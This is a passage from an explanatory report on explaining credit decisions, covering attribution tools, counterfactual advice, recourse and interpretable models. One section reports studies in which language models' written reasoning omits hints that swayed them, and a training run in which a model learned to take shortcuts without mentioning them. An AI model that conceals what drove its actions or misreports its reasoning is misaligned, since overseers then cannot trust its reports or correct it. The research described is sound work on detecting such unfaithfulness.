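A lender that tries several explanation tools will often get different answers. In Blattner and Spiess's study, pairs of SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.4 of the four inputs for the logistic regression. For the complex models, pairs of SHAP tools agreed on an average of 1.8 inputs, and pairs of LIME results agreed on only 0.3.

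Blattner and Spiess report that most of the disagreement among good tools disappears once related inputs are grouped, but this depends on how broad the groups are. Sorting the inputs into 14 kinds of information, such as credit limits or mild delinquency, raised the SHAP tools' agreement on complex models only from 1.8 to about 2.3. Sorting them by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but with only four types, the tools would often have agreed by chance. Reason codes are closer to the 14 kinds of information, so two lenders with the same model and equally good tools could differ on nearly half the reasons they gave an applicant.

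Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

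*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This might make a lender's reasons more consistent, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can share the same fault. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, as Shapley values and LIME do about the invented applicant, because they measure different things.

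The reasons a lender gives can also change when it retrains its model. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 sets of boosted trees on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, varying only the random seed, a number that determines the computer's random choices. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. SHAP ranked the credit limit as the most important input in 96 models and second in the other four. But an input of middling importance, which recorded whether the customer was using revolving credit in August 2005, ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st out of 79.

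These rankings describe whole models. The reasons for a single refusal may vary more, because totals over thousands of accounts smooth out differences, and an input that ranks 30th overall can still be decisive for one person.

An explanation can be unstable across the 100 models and still be faithful to each one. If the models weigh the inputs differently, a faithful explanation has to change with the model. Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before a lender gives applicants a reason whose ranking is unstable, but a lender that dropped such reasons could break Regulation B, which forbids it to leave out a principal reason. The instability does show that an applicant's reasons, and perhaps the decision itself in a close case, can depend on a random number.

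### What an attribution cannot show

Two models can give the same attribution for an input but respond differently when that input changes. For example, two models might score applicants on card use alone. In the first, the log odds rise steadily from −3 at zero use to −2 at 50 percent of the card limit. In the second, they rise from −3 at zero use to −1.5 at 40 percent, then fall to −2 at 50 percent. Under either model, an applicant who uses 50 percent of her limit would learn that this added 1.0 to her log odds, compared with someone who uses none. She would probably infer that using slightly less would lower her risk. Cutting her use to 45 percent would lower it under the first model but raise it under the second.

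Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers Shapley values, integrated gradients and any other method whose values add up to the gap from the reference and treat inputs separately when they don't interact. Someone then uses the values to decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. If the model could be any member of a rich family, such as neural networks of reasonable size, then

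sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising one possibility when it is true, and specificity is the chance of recognising the other when it is true, each measured on the model where that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and the attribution cannot guarantee anything better.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. Because the values must add up to the gap, they depend on how the model behaves all the way to the reference applicant. Someone could therefore produce any attribution they liked by altering the model far from the refused applicant, without changing how it treats records similar to hers.

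Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a guarantee for the worst case might matter little if bad cases were rare. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They checked whether attributions revealed which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that look only at similar records sometimes did much better on tabular data. SHAP's poor results here need not conflict with its success in Blattner and Spiess's neighbour test, which compared different applicants rather than small changes to one record.

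The theorem doesn't rule out every reliable explanation. Attributions describe the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and the slope of the score at an applicant's record shows the effect of a very small change. Anyone who can run the model can answer a specific question by changing the record and scoring it again many times. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 scores are enough to detect, more than 90 percent of the time, whether small changes to ten inputs affect a model whose output doesn't jump too abruptly. A lender can also constrain its model to prevent the misleading cases. For example, if more card use can never lower the estimated risk, the curve with a peak is impossible.

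*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning a value to each input separately cannot capture some very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, but that assigning values to groups of inputs can. This supports the Wells Fargo researchers' decision to group related inputs before dividing the score.

An attribution also cannot show an applicant whether the decision was wrong. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Needs Formalization*, argue that popular methods are unreliable for finding faults in models or data, because they give importance to inputs that are unrelated to the outcome. In lending, a card balance might consist of old debt, which predicts default, and this month's purchases, which don't. A good model would subtract the purchases from the balance. If a refused applicant has a $3,000 balance and $200 of purchases, and the reference applicant has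 the same balance and $2,800 of purchases, the attribution assigns the whole difference in their scores to her low purchases. The model is right, because she owes $2,800 of old debt and the reference applicant owes $200, but the attribution makes its decision look like a mistake even though it is faithful to the model. To find a real mistake, she would need to know how often borrowers like her default.

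Someone who controls a model can manipulate its explanations to hide what it does, as earlier research cited by Krishna and colleagues has shown.

### Language models' accounts of themselves

A language model can explain a recommendation by writing out its reasons. This differs from an attribution, which a separate program calculates from the model's scores. The model generates its reasons as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match what led to the recommendation. Shanklin and colleagues exclude research on such explanations from their analysis.

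Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint in the question. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a professor's opinion. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 percent. Both models are long out of date, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

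Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A lender could make a similar mistake by penalising every recommendation that mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. The model might then learn to use the neighbourhood without mentioning it.

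Whether an explanation is true to the model matters for credit memos, in which bank staff set out the case for or against a loan. If a scorecard or boosted trees produce the score and a language model only puts the attribution into prose, staff can compare the memo with the attribution. If the language model also makes the recommendation, staff can check the memo's facts and arguments, but this does not prove that the model based its recommendation on them.

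The bank can test for omissions by changing one fact in many past files. Suppose changing the applicant's employer reverses 60 of 1,000 recommendations, but only 15 of the 60 original memos mention the employer. The other 45 probably left out a fact that mattered. The bank should also run the unchanged files twice, because a language model's answers can vary by chance.

Until a lender has such evidence, it cannot safely copy reasons from a language model's memo into an adverse action notice. American supervisors' guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, so it gives the lender no standard to follow. The lender is safer if a loan officer studies the application and decides independently, because the reasons must then come from what the officer reviewed. If the officer accepts the model's recommendation without doing this, anything missing from the memo will probably be missing from the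 notice.

### How faithful a refusal notice needs to be

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can reply that an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose. FinRegLab takes a similar view, advising lenders to choose and test a tool for each task because no single tool performed best at every task. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would prefer lenders to use models that people can interpret directly.

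The reply works fairly well for an American refusal notice, because the notice usually lists no more than four factors, without showing how much each counted or how they combined. A bank's validators need much more, and attributions don't reliably show how a model would behave if circumstances changed.

Small errors in an attribution matter to the applicant only if they change the list of principal reasons. The invented applicant's Shapley values of 1.6, 1.4 and 0.6 would stay in the same order if each were wrong by 0.05. If a larger model's fourth and fifth factors contributed 0.31 and 0.29, the same error could change which of them was listed, but neither is much more important than the other. Larger errors are harder to excuse, because a lender should not list a factor that the model ignored or counted in the applicant's favour, or omit one that dominated the result.

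Regulators have not set a numerical threshold for how accurate an explanation must be. FinRegLab notes that even the CFPB's 2022 circular, since withdrawn, did not include one. Blattner and Spiess's results give some idea of what lenders can achieve. On complex models, the better SHAP tools failed the neighbour test for 4 percent of refused applicants, or about 120 of the 3,000. A failure does not prove the reasons wrong, but a lender could have someone review those cases before sending the notices. The worst SHAP tool failed for 24 percent, or about 720 applicants, which would be hard to defend when better tools exist.

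A lender can also check each notice by scoring the record again, once without the listed factors and once with only those factors. If they explain the refusal, the applicant should pass the first time and be refused the second. Suppose the invented lender, whose cutoff is −2, lists the missed payment and the short history in its notice to the applicant with all three marks. She would score −3.0 without those two marks and pass, so the refusal did depend on them. But she would also pass with only those two, at −2.2, so they do not explain the refusal by themselves. A notice that lists card use and the missed payment meets both conditions, because she would score −3.4 without them and −1.0 with only them. When a model has hundreds of inputs, even the four largest factors will often fail this check, so the lender should group related inputs first and treat a failure as a reason to review the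 notice.

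## Saying what would have changed the decision

A refused applicant who receives a list of principal reasons can learn what counted against her, but not what to do about it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) illustrates the difference with the example of Mario, a homeowner whose bank refuses him a loan for renovations. He might ask which factors led to the refusal, or how he could improve his chances next time.

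A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000.

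If a lender tells an applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, it can check that statement by changing the income in her record and scoring it again. The check doesn't require understanding how the model works, so the method suits a deep network as well as a scorecard. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that such statements may be enough under the GDPR. But each statement covers only one altered record and one version of the model, and it leaves out everything else that counted against her.

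### Finding the nearest approved record

Many altered records would pass, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the applicant's own. If x is her record, x′ the altered record, f the model's score and y′ the score she needs, they solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises records that miss the needed score, and the computer raises its multiplier, λ, until the miss is small enough. The second term, d, is the distance between the two records. The software that trains a network by adjusting its weights can also run this search, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the record instead.

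The answer depends heavily on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, or how far a typical person is from the median. If that is $10,000 for income and four years for the age of an account, a change of $5,000 counts as 0.5 and a change of one year as 0.25. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs.

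"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" tests several ways of measuring the distance between a person's real data and the altered data that would change the decision. The test uses a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had a college grade average of 2.7, an entrance exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. The table shows what would have raised the prediction to average.

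| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each input's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each input's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is impossible because American grade averages usually stop at about 4. For two Black students, the nearest record also changed their race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect.

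The recommended distance also cannot be computed for some yes-or-no inputs. If only one applicant in ten has missed a payment, the typical deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the lender needs another rule for that input.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that any scale taken from the lender's data is somewhat arbitrary. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000. Suppose an applicant would pass at both lenders with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would count the extra income as 1.6 years and advise her to stay in her job. The second would count it as 0.8 years and advise her to earn more. Neither scale measures how hard either change would be for her.

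### Advice an applicant can follow

The invented lender refuses anyone whose log odds of default are above −2. The applicant it refused has all three marks against her and scores −0.4. The table shows the effect of removing one mark at a time.

| Change | New log odds | Decision | Can she bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low card use | −2.2 | approve | Yes, if she can pay down her cards |
| No recent missed payment | −2.4 | approve | Only by waiting |
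| Longer credit history | −1.0 | refuse | Only by waiting |

If each change counts as one step, low card use and a clean payment record are equally close to her current situation, but she can act only on her card use. The Shapley values measured against an applicant with no marks rank the missed payment first, which points her to something she cannot undo.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build this distinction into the search. They use "recourse" to mean a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing inputs within her control. Their method finds the action a that solves

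min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

Here A(x) is the set of changes open to a person with record x. She cannot change her age, she can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and her number of credit cards must be a whole number. The method can list several ways for her to get approved, each changing different inputs. If there is no way, the method proves it, at least for models that add up weighted inputs, such as a scorecard.

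A lender can use the method to audit a model before putting it into use. In data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues found that among models of almost equal accuracy, some left certain people with no route to approval because one input recorded whether they had ever defaulted. Recording whether they had defaulted recently would have given them a route.

In another test, they trained one model on borrowers of all ages and another without anyone under 35. The typical young adult refused by the first model had to move at least one input by 14 percentiles to pass, compared with 66 percentiles for the second. Lenders could also design models to make such efforts more equal, but *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes such training methods for credit scoring as comparatively underdeveloped.

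Even a feasible change can be bad advice. One of the lists of changes that Ustun and colleagues generated for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The model had evidently learned a weight with the wrong sign, so the search treated a late payment as an improvement.

### How often the usual reasons help

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measured how often the usual lists of reasons include something useful to act on. They trained models on public lending data and checked every feasible change to each refused applicant's record. The last column shows how often the four inputs with the largest SHAP values included at least one that the applicant could change, with no other changes, to win approval.

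| Data and model | No route to approval | Needs several changes | One change is enough | SHAP lists such a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans, logistic regression | 22% | 37% | 41% | 23% |
| Home equity loans, boosted trees | 53% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 12% | 12% | 76% | 57% |

For the logistic regression, 77 percent of SHAP lists included no input that would have changed the decision if altered alone. Most of those lists went to people for whom no single change would have worked. Among the 41 percent of people who could have passed with one change, SHAP listed a suitable input for just over half, and LIME for fewer than one in five.

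Cheon and colleagues propose listing only inputs that could change the decision, ranked by the share of feasible new values that would lead to approval. They would give no list to applicants who could not get approved by changing a single input. An American lender could add this list to its notice, but it must still give the principal reasons for its decision, even if the applicant cannot change them. Barocas and colleagues point out that advice covering only what is easy to change might hide that a decision depended mainly on something the applicant cannot control.

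Naming the right input may not be enough either, because applicants may still not know which way to change it or by how much. In one set of boosted trees, an applicant using 99 percent of her credit limit would have passed at 66 percent but not at 55. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have passed only if that income had fallen by at least 581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn to reward a lower income. These were research models, and some lenders impose constraints that would prevent such results by letting an input move the score in only one direction.

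### Side effects and the lender's choice

A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the rest constant, but people often can't change one input without affecting others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who needs a higher income. If she takes a better-paid job, her length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise, her length of employment grows too, and she may be approved with a smaller increase than the lender specified. If she doesn't know that length of employment counts, she has no reason to avoid changing jobs.

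The invented applicant could benefit from a similar side effect. By the time her missed payment is no longer recent, her credit history may no longer be short. She would then score −3.0, well below the −2.4 the table gives for the missed payment alone.

The lender also chooses which true statement to make. Six of the eight kinds of applicant pass the invented lender's test, so the lender could truthfully describe six different records that would have been approved. A real lender can also choose what kind of approval to describe. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify at the interest rate most profitable to itself, without mentioning that other changes would get her a cheaper loan.

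To give better advice, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, which most people would not want it to collect. It could instead offer many alternatives and let her choose, but enough alternatives would reveal the model. Lenders that treat their models as trade secrets are unlikely to offer that many.

### When the lender retrains its model

Following advice can take months, and the lender may change its model or cutoff in the meantime. Suppose the invented applicant pays down her cards, expecting to score −2.2. If retraining has raised the weight on a short history from 0.6 to 0.9, she scores −1.9 and the lender refuses her again. The lender would also refuse her if it kept the same model but moved its cutoff to −2.3 because it was worried about the economy.

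Safer advice would have been to pay down her cards and wait until her history was no longer short. That would have brought her to −2.8, enough to pass in both cases, but it requires more of her.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) studied this trade-off in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, with 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, including several on credit. They tested three methods for producing "robust" advice, meaning advice likely to remain valid after the model is retrained. More robust advice generally steered people towards the kinds of records for which favourable outcomes clearly outnumbered unfavourable ones. Those records usually resemble the majority's, so minority groups had to make larger changes. In some runs, the advice became more demanding without becoming more reliable.

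Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should share the burden. Developers often train many models that predict about equally well, and the lender could pick the one that honours the most past advice. If a single retrained model has a probability p of approving someone who followed her advice, the chance that at least one of k independently drawn models does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each model has a 60 percent chance of keeping one applicant's advice valid, having three models to choose from raises that chance to 94 percent. This calculation considers the applicant alone, but a lender must use the same model for everybody. In the experiments, choosing among ten models still kept more advice valid. It helped most where about half the advice would otherwise have stayed valid, and very little where nearly all of it had failed.

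Advice designed to last can still fail if conditions keep changing. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) created robust advice and then updated the model continually as 2,000 new records arrived. Between 29 and 35 percent of the advice remained valid on one stream of artificial data, between 71 and 75 percent on another, and at least 99 percent on a third. Adjusting the advice as the model changed kept at least 95 percent of it valid. For a borrower, though, an adjustment could mean a letter that changes what she has to do after she has already paid off half her credit cards.

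Researchers have worked on the problem since 2020. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced the first method for finding advice that still works after the model changes, and tested it partly on lending data. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) notes that advice should also work when people follow it slightly inexactly, such as by reducing card use to 52 percent instead of 50.

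In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju made the first measurements of how often advice fails after a model is retrained. They generated advice using models trained on a German credit dataset, then retrained the models on a corrected version of the data. Depending on the method, between 0 and 8 percent of the advice failed with logistic regression and between 8 and 24 percent with boosted trees. For one other type of model, all the advice from one method failed and none from another did. The dataset had only 900 loans, so the exact rates mean little. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice requiring smaller changes is more likely to fail because it leaves the applicant closer to the cutoff. Searching for the nearest approved record therefore tends to produce fragile advice.

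### Improving or gaming the score

Advice can also fail because many people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) distinguish improvement, which changes the actual outcome, from gaming, which changes only the model's prediction. An applicant who pays down her credit cards from her salary owes less and is probably more likely to repay a new loan. If she pays them down with a relative's loan that the credit bureau never sees, her card balances fall just as much, but her total debt stays the same.

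Suppose 1,000 borrowers have low card use and 5 percent of them default. Then 500 people with a 20 percent risk of default move their balances where the lender can't see them. Now 1,500 people appear to have low card use and 150 of them default, a rate of 10 percent. A retrained model would treat low card use as weaker evidence that a borrower will repay. It would refuse some people who followed the advice, and it might also refuse some who had always kept their balances low.

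König and colleagues simulated this process with several kinds of data, including college admissions based on predicted first-year grades. After they refitted the model, acceptance fell by nearly 80 percent among applicants who had followed standard counterfactual advice, but it did not fall among those who had followed advice to change only causes of good grades. The researchers had deliberately made gaming the model easier than improving those causes, so the 80 percent figure does not show what would happen in lending.

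They recommend advising people only on changes that would make them better qualified. This may be difficult for a lender, because its data show what predicts default but not what causes it. High card debt is plausibly a cause, since repayments use up income, whereas a missed payment is more often a symptom of money trouble. SCHUFA's published score gives many points for old accounts and a long time at the same address, which are hard to fake quickly, but an applicant who lacks them can do little except wait.

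### Whether the lender must keep its word

The explanation laws described earlier require a lender to explain a decision it has already made. None of them obliges the lender to approve an applicant because she followed its advice. But a statement worded as a firm promise might bind the lender under ordinary contract or consumer law, depending on the country.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. Wachter and colleagues' original proposal was milder, that a lender could either keep using the old model for an applicant or agree by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a fixed period. Ganesh and colleagues call recourse an "implicit contract", but they are making an ethical argument, not describing existing law.

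Keeping its promise to an applicant who narrowly misses the cutoff would cost the invented lender little. After the model is retrained, the applicant who paid down her cards has a 13.0 percent chance of default, compared with 11.9 percent at the cutoff. If a default costs $5,000, the lender's expected loss on her loan is about $55 more than on a loan to the riskiest borrower it normally accepts. The lender could limit the promise to six months and require that nothing else in her record gets worse. Keeping these promises would cost much more in a recession, because the lender would owe loans to many people whose records still met the terms but whose risk had risen at the same time.

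## Models that can be read directly and what they cost in accuracy

A lender could avoid most of the problems with post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read. The fifth premise of the opacity argument is that such models are less accurate than opaque ones. This looks mostly false for ordinary tables of credit data if the lender uses a modern interpretable model rather than a plain scorecard. It is more plausible for text, images and long transaction histories.

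### One curve per input

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A scorecard is a coarse version of this, with a few steps in place of each curve. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), described in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025), finds the curves automatically. Like ordinary boosting, it corrects the model's errors with small trees, but each tree uses only one input. It cycles through the inputs up to ten thousand times.

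The program can therefore add up all the trees for card use and store the total as one curve. An analyst can look up what 85 percent card use adds to the log odds, and the answer is the same for every applicant.

Neural additive models have the same form, but a separate small neural network produces each curve. Each network has only one input, so plotting its output against that input shows everything it does, and nobody has to understand the weights. A neural network can therefore have several layers and still be readable, as long as it doesn't mix the inputs.

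The invented lender's formula does mix them, because it adds 0.8 only when high card use (U) and a missed payment (M) occur together. Suppose half of all applicants have each mark, independently of the others. The additive formula closest to the lender's, measured by squared error in the log odds, is then

log odds of default = −4.2 + 1.4U + 1.6M + 0.6Y

The joint effect is split equally between the two marks. The three weights equal the refused applicant's Shapley values when the reference applicant has no marks, but here they are the model itself. The table shows applicants without a short history (Y). A short history adds 0.6 in both formulas.

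| Marks | Lender's formula | Additive formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.0 | −4.2 | +0.2 |
| High card use | −3.0 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Missed payment | −2.8 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Both | −1.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 |

With a cutoff of −2, the two formulas lead to the same decision for all eight kinds of applicant. With a cutoff of −2.1, they differ on applicants with a missed payment and a short history. The additive formula scores these applicants at −2.0 and refuses them, while the lender's formula scores them at −2.2 and approves them.

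Both formulas put the eight kinds of applicant in the same order, so they have the same AUC. The lender could restore its original decisions by using a slightly higher cutoff with the additive formula. Leaving out an interaction lowers the AUC only if it changes the order of applicants, as it must when the same characteristic raises the risk for some people and lowers it for others.

### Adding selected pairs

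An EBM can also include a small table for a pair of inputs. If the EBM adds the last column of the table above as a correction for card use and missed payments, it matches the lender's formula exactly.

Such a correction is easy to misread. It adds 0.2 for people with neither mark, which can look as if a clean record made them riskier. Schwartz and colleagues found a similar pattern in an EBM trained on real loans. Its table for income and loan size seemed to suggest that high earners with small loans were more likely to default than low earners with large ones. They concluded that this contradicted basic financial reasoning. The pattern may have been an error, but the table only corrects the separate curves for income and loan size, which ran in the expected directions. A reader has to add all three together before judging. Including nine pairs improved one measure of accuracy by at most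 0.4 percent, so the lender could have left them all out.

A flexible model will find faint interactions almost everywhere, and many of them are noise. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) proposes training two models on separate data and keeping a pair of variables only if the second model reproduces the first model's pattern at a meaningful strength. In French motor insurance data, 78 percent of the first model's strongest interaction, between a vehicle's age and its brand, reappeared in the second model. Only 3 percent of the fifth strongest, between the vehicle's age and the region, reappeared.

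The selected pairs of variables gave 90 percent of the improvement from adding every pair. On two credit datasets, the method kept few pairs, and its models predicted as well as the purely additive ones or slightly better. Interactions may therefore matter more for pricing car insurance than for scoring loan applicants from tabular data.

Penalised logistic tree regression handles interactions differently. Developers fit tiny trees with one or two splits, turn them into yes-or-no columns, and run a logistic regression on the original and new columns together. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful columns towards zero. Suppose one tree picks out applicants with high card use but no missed payment, and call that column X. The formula

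log odds of default = −4 + 1.8U + 1.2M + 0.6Y − 0.8X

gives every applicant the same score as the lender's own. But 100 inputs can produce about 5,000 new columns, so the model is readable only if the penalty removes nearly all of them. In Schwartz and colleagues' tests, it predicted less well than both the EBM and XGBoost's boosted trees.

### Networks that move in one direction

Equifax, a large American credit bureau, offers NeuroDecision, which uses a neural network constrained so that the estimated risk moves in only one direction as each input rises. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, note that Equifax's method and model are proprietary.

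One simple way to build such a network is to code every input so that higher values should mean more risk, and to allow no negative weights. If each neuron's output also never falls when its input rises, raising an input cannot lower the final score. The hidden neuron that represented the invented lender's interaction meets these conditions.

The constraint guarantees that a reason such as "credit use too high" states the direction of the effect correctly. It does not show how much each input counted or how the inputs combined, so the lender still needs an attribution. Such a network is easier to explain than an unconstrained one but is not interpretable in the sense used here. The constraint may also prevent the network from learning a real pattern, such as the higher risk of people who hardly use their credit.

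Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of constraint to a model people can read. They replaced each input with a series of yes-or-no questions and required the points for each answer to be zero or more. For example, one input is an outside estimate of the applicant's credit quality, where higher is better. Being below 81 adds 0.768 points, below 76 another 0.595, below 71 another 0.748 and below 64 another 0.782, so a better estimate can never increase the points. Everyone with an estimate also gets −1.094 points, so an applicant with an estimate of 33 gets 1.799 in total and one with 73 gets 0.269.

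The model sorts 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and age of accounts. It estimates the default risk from each group, then combines the ten estimates. It resembles a small neural network in which every hidden neuron has a name. Its reasons still need editing. For one applicant with a 95 percent risk, two of the four most important factors were that her accounts were on average no more than 48 months old and no more than 69 months old, so a notice would have to merge them.

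### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for interpretable models comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her argument has four main premises:

1. When data come in tables whose columns have clear meanings, interpretable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones.
2. A post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere. If it did, the firm could use the explanation as its model.
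3. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. For example, a heat map shows which part of a photograph a network used, but not what it made of that part.
4. People find it hard to combine an opaque score with facts outside the data, and complicated models invite mistakes in use.

She concludes that firms should not use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well. She suggests that governments consider making this a rule, or at least require firms that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones would be. Many American lenders already make this comparison during validation.

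The second premise is true of explanations that try to reproduce a whole model, but a lender often needs less than that. For example, the lender can verify and state exactly that an applicant would have been approved with lower card use. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests the premise by turning explanations into predictors and comparing their accuracy with the original model's. The gap was small on its datasets, and the paper concludes that adding explanations to an accurate opaque model preserves its accuracy and loses little of what an interpretable model would have shown.

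Rudin's example for the fourth premise is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 answers, and if people enter 1 percent of them wrongly, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. Such errors matter less to a lender that takes its data automatically from a credit bureau.

COMPAS also illustrates Rudin's first premise. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. But COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and she says it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is a good argument against buying a secret product, but it is weak evidence about deep learning.

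Her point about what happens after training is more relevant to lenders. Working on failures in New York City's power grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1 percent. Reading the models, correcting the data and trying again improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. A comparison on a fixed dataset can understate the value of an interpretable model because it leaves out the improvements people make after reading the model.

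### Measured gaps in accuracy

Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on loans from Lending Club, an American platform where individuals lent to one another, and tested them on later loans. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports results for Taiwanese credit card accounts. The table also includes Chen and colleagues' results for American home equity credit lines and a medical comparison from *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026).

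| Data | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | Not tested | 0.775 |
| Home equity credit lines | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Survey on heart attacks | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.844 |

The EBM's small lead on the Lending Club data does not show that it is better than boosted trees, because the researchers did not tune their models extensively. It is still good evidence that using a readable model sacrificed little or no accuracy. The researchers also cut the inputs from 87 to 10 without losing much accuracy.

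The Taiwanese data show a large accuracy gap, but only for a scorecard that sorted numerical inputs into bands and forced the predicted risk to only rise or only fall across them. A more flexible additive model might have closed part of the gap.

Kanziga and colleagues instead combined the scorecard with boosted trees that correct its errors. The combination reached an AUC of 0.776, slightly above the boosted trees alone. For each borrower they calculated what share of the prediction came from the scorecard:

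share = scorecard's probability / (scorecard's probability + size of the correction)

They called a prediction fully interpretable if the share was at least 90 percent, and driven by the trees if it was below 70 percent. By this measure, only 6 percent of predictions were fully interpretable, and 65 percent were driven by the trees.

The fully interpretable group had a default rate of 69.5 percent, which the researchers take to mean that the scorecard still determines predictions for the riskiest cases. They acknowledge that the formula partly guarantees this result. With a correction of 5 percentage points, the scorecard's share is 92 percent for a borrower it rates at 60 percent risk but only 67 percent for one it rates at 10 percent. The group driven by the trees had a default rate of 12.5 percent, so a lender with a cutoff near that level would rely on the opaque part of the model for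 many of its borderline decisions.

In a second test, on survey data from four East African countries, the opaque part drove 66 percent of predictions for rural people and 48 percent for urban people. The model predicted who had a bank account, not who would default, but a lender using such a model might find it harder to explain decisions about people who already have less access to credit.

Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, while an additive model with smooth curves had an AUC of 0.900. A gap of that size would matter to a selective lender. Baesens and colleagues, reviewing credit research, write that new interpretable methods often lose little accuracy. They also report that boosted trees, often with post-hoc explanations, remain the standard choice for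 a highly accurate credit score.

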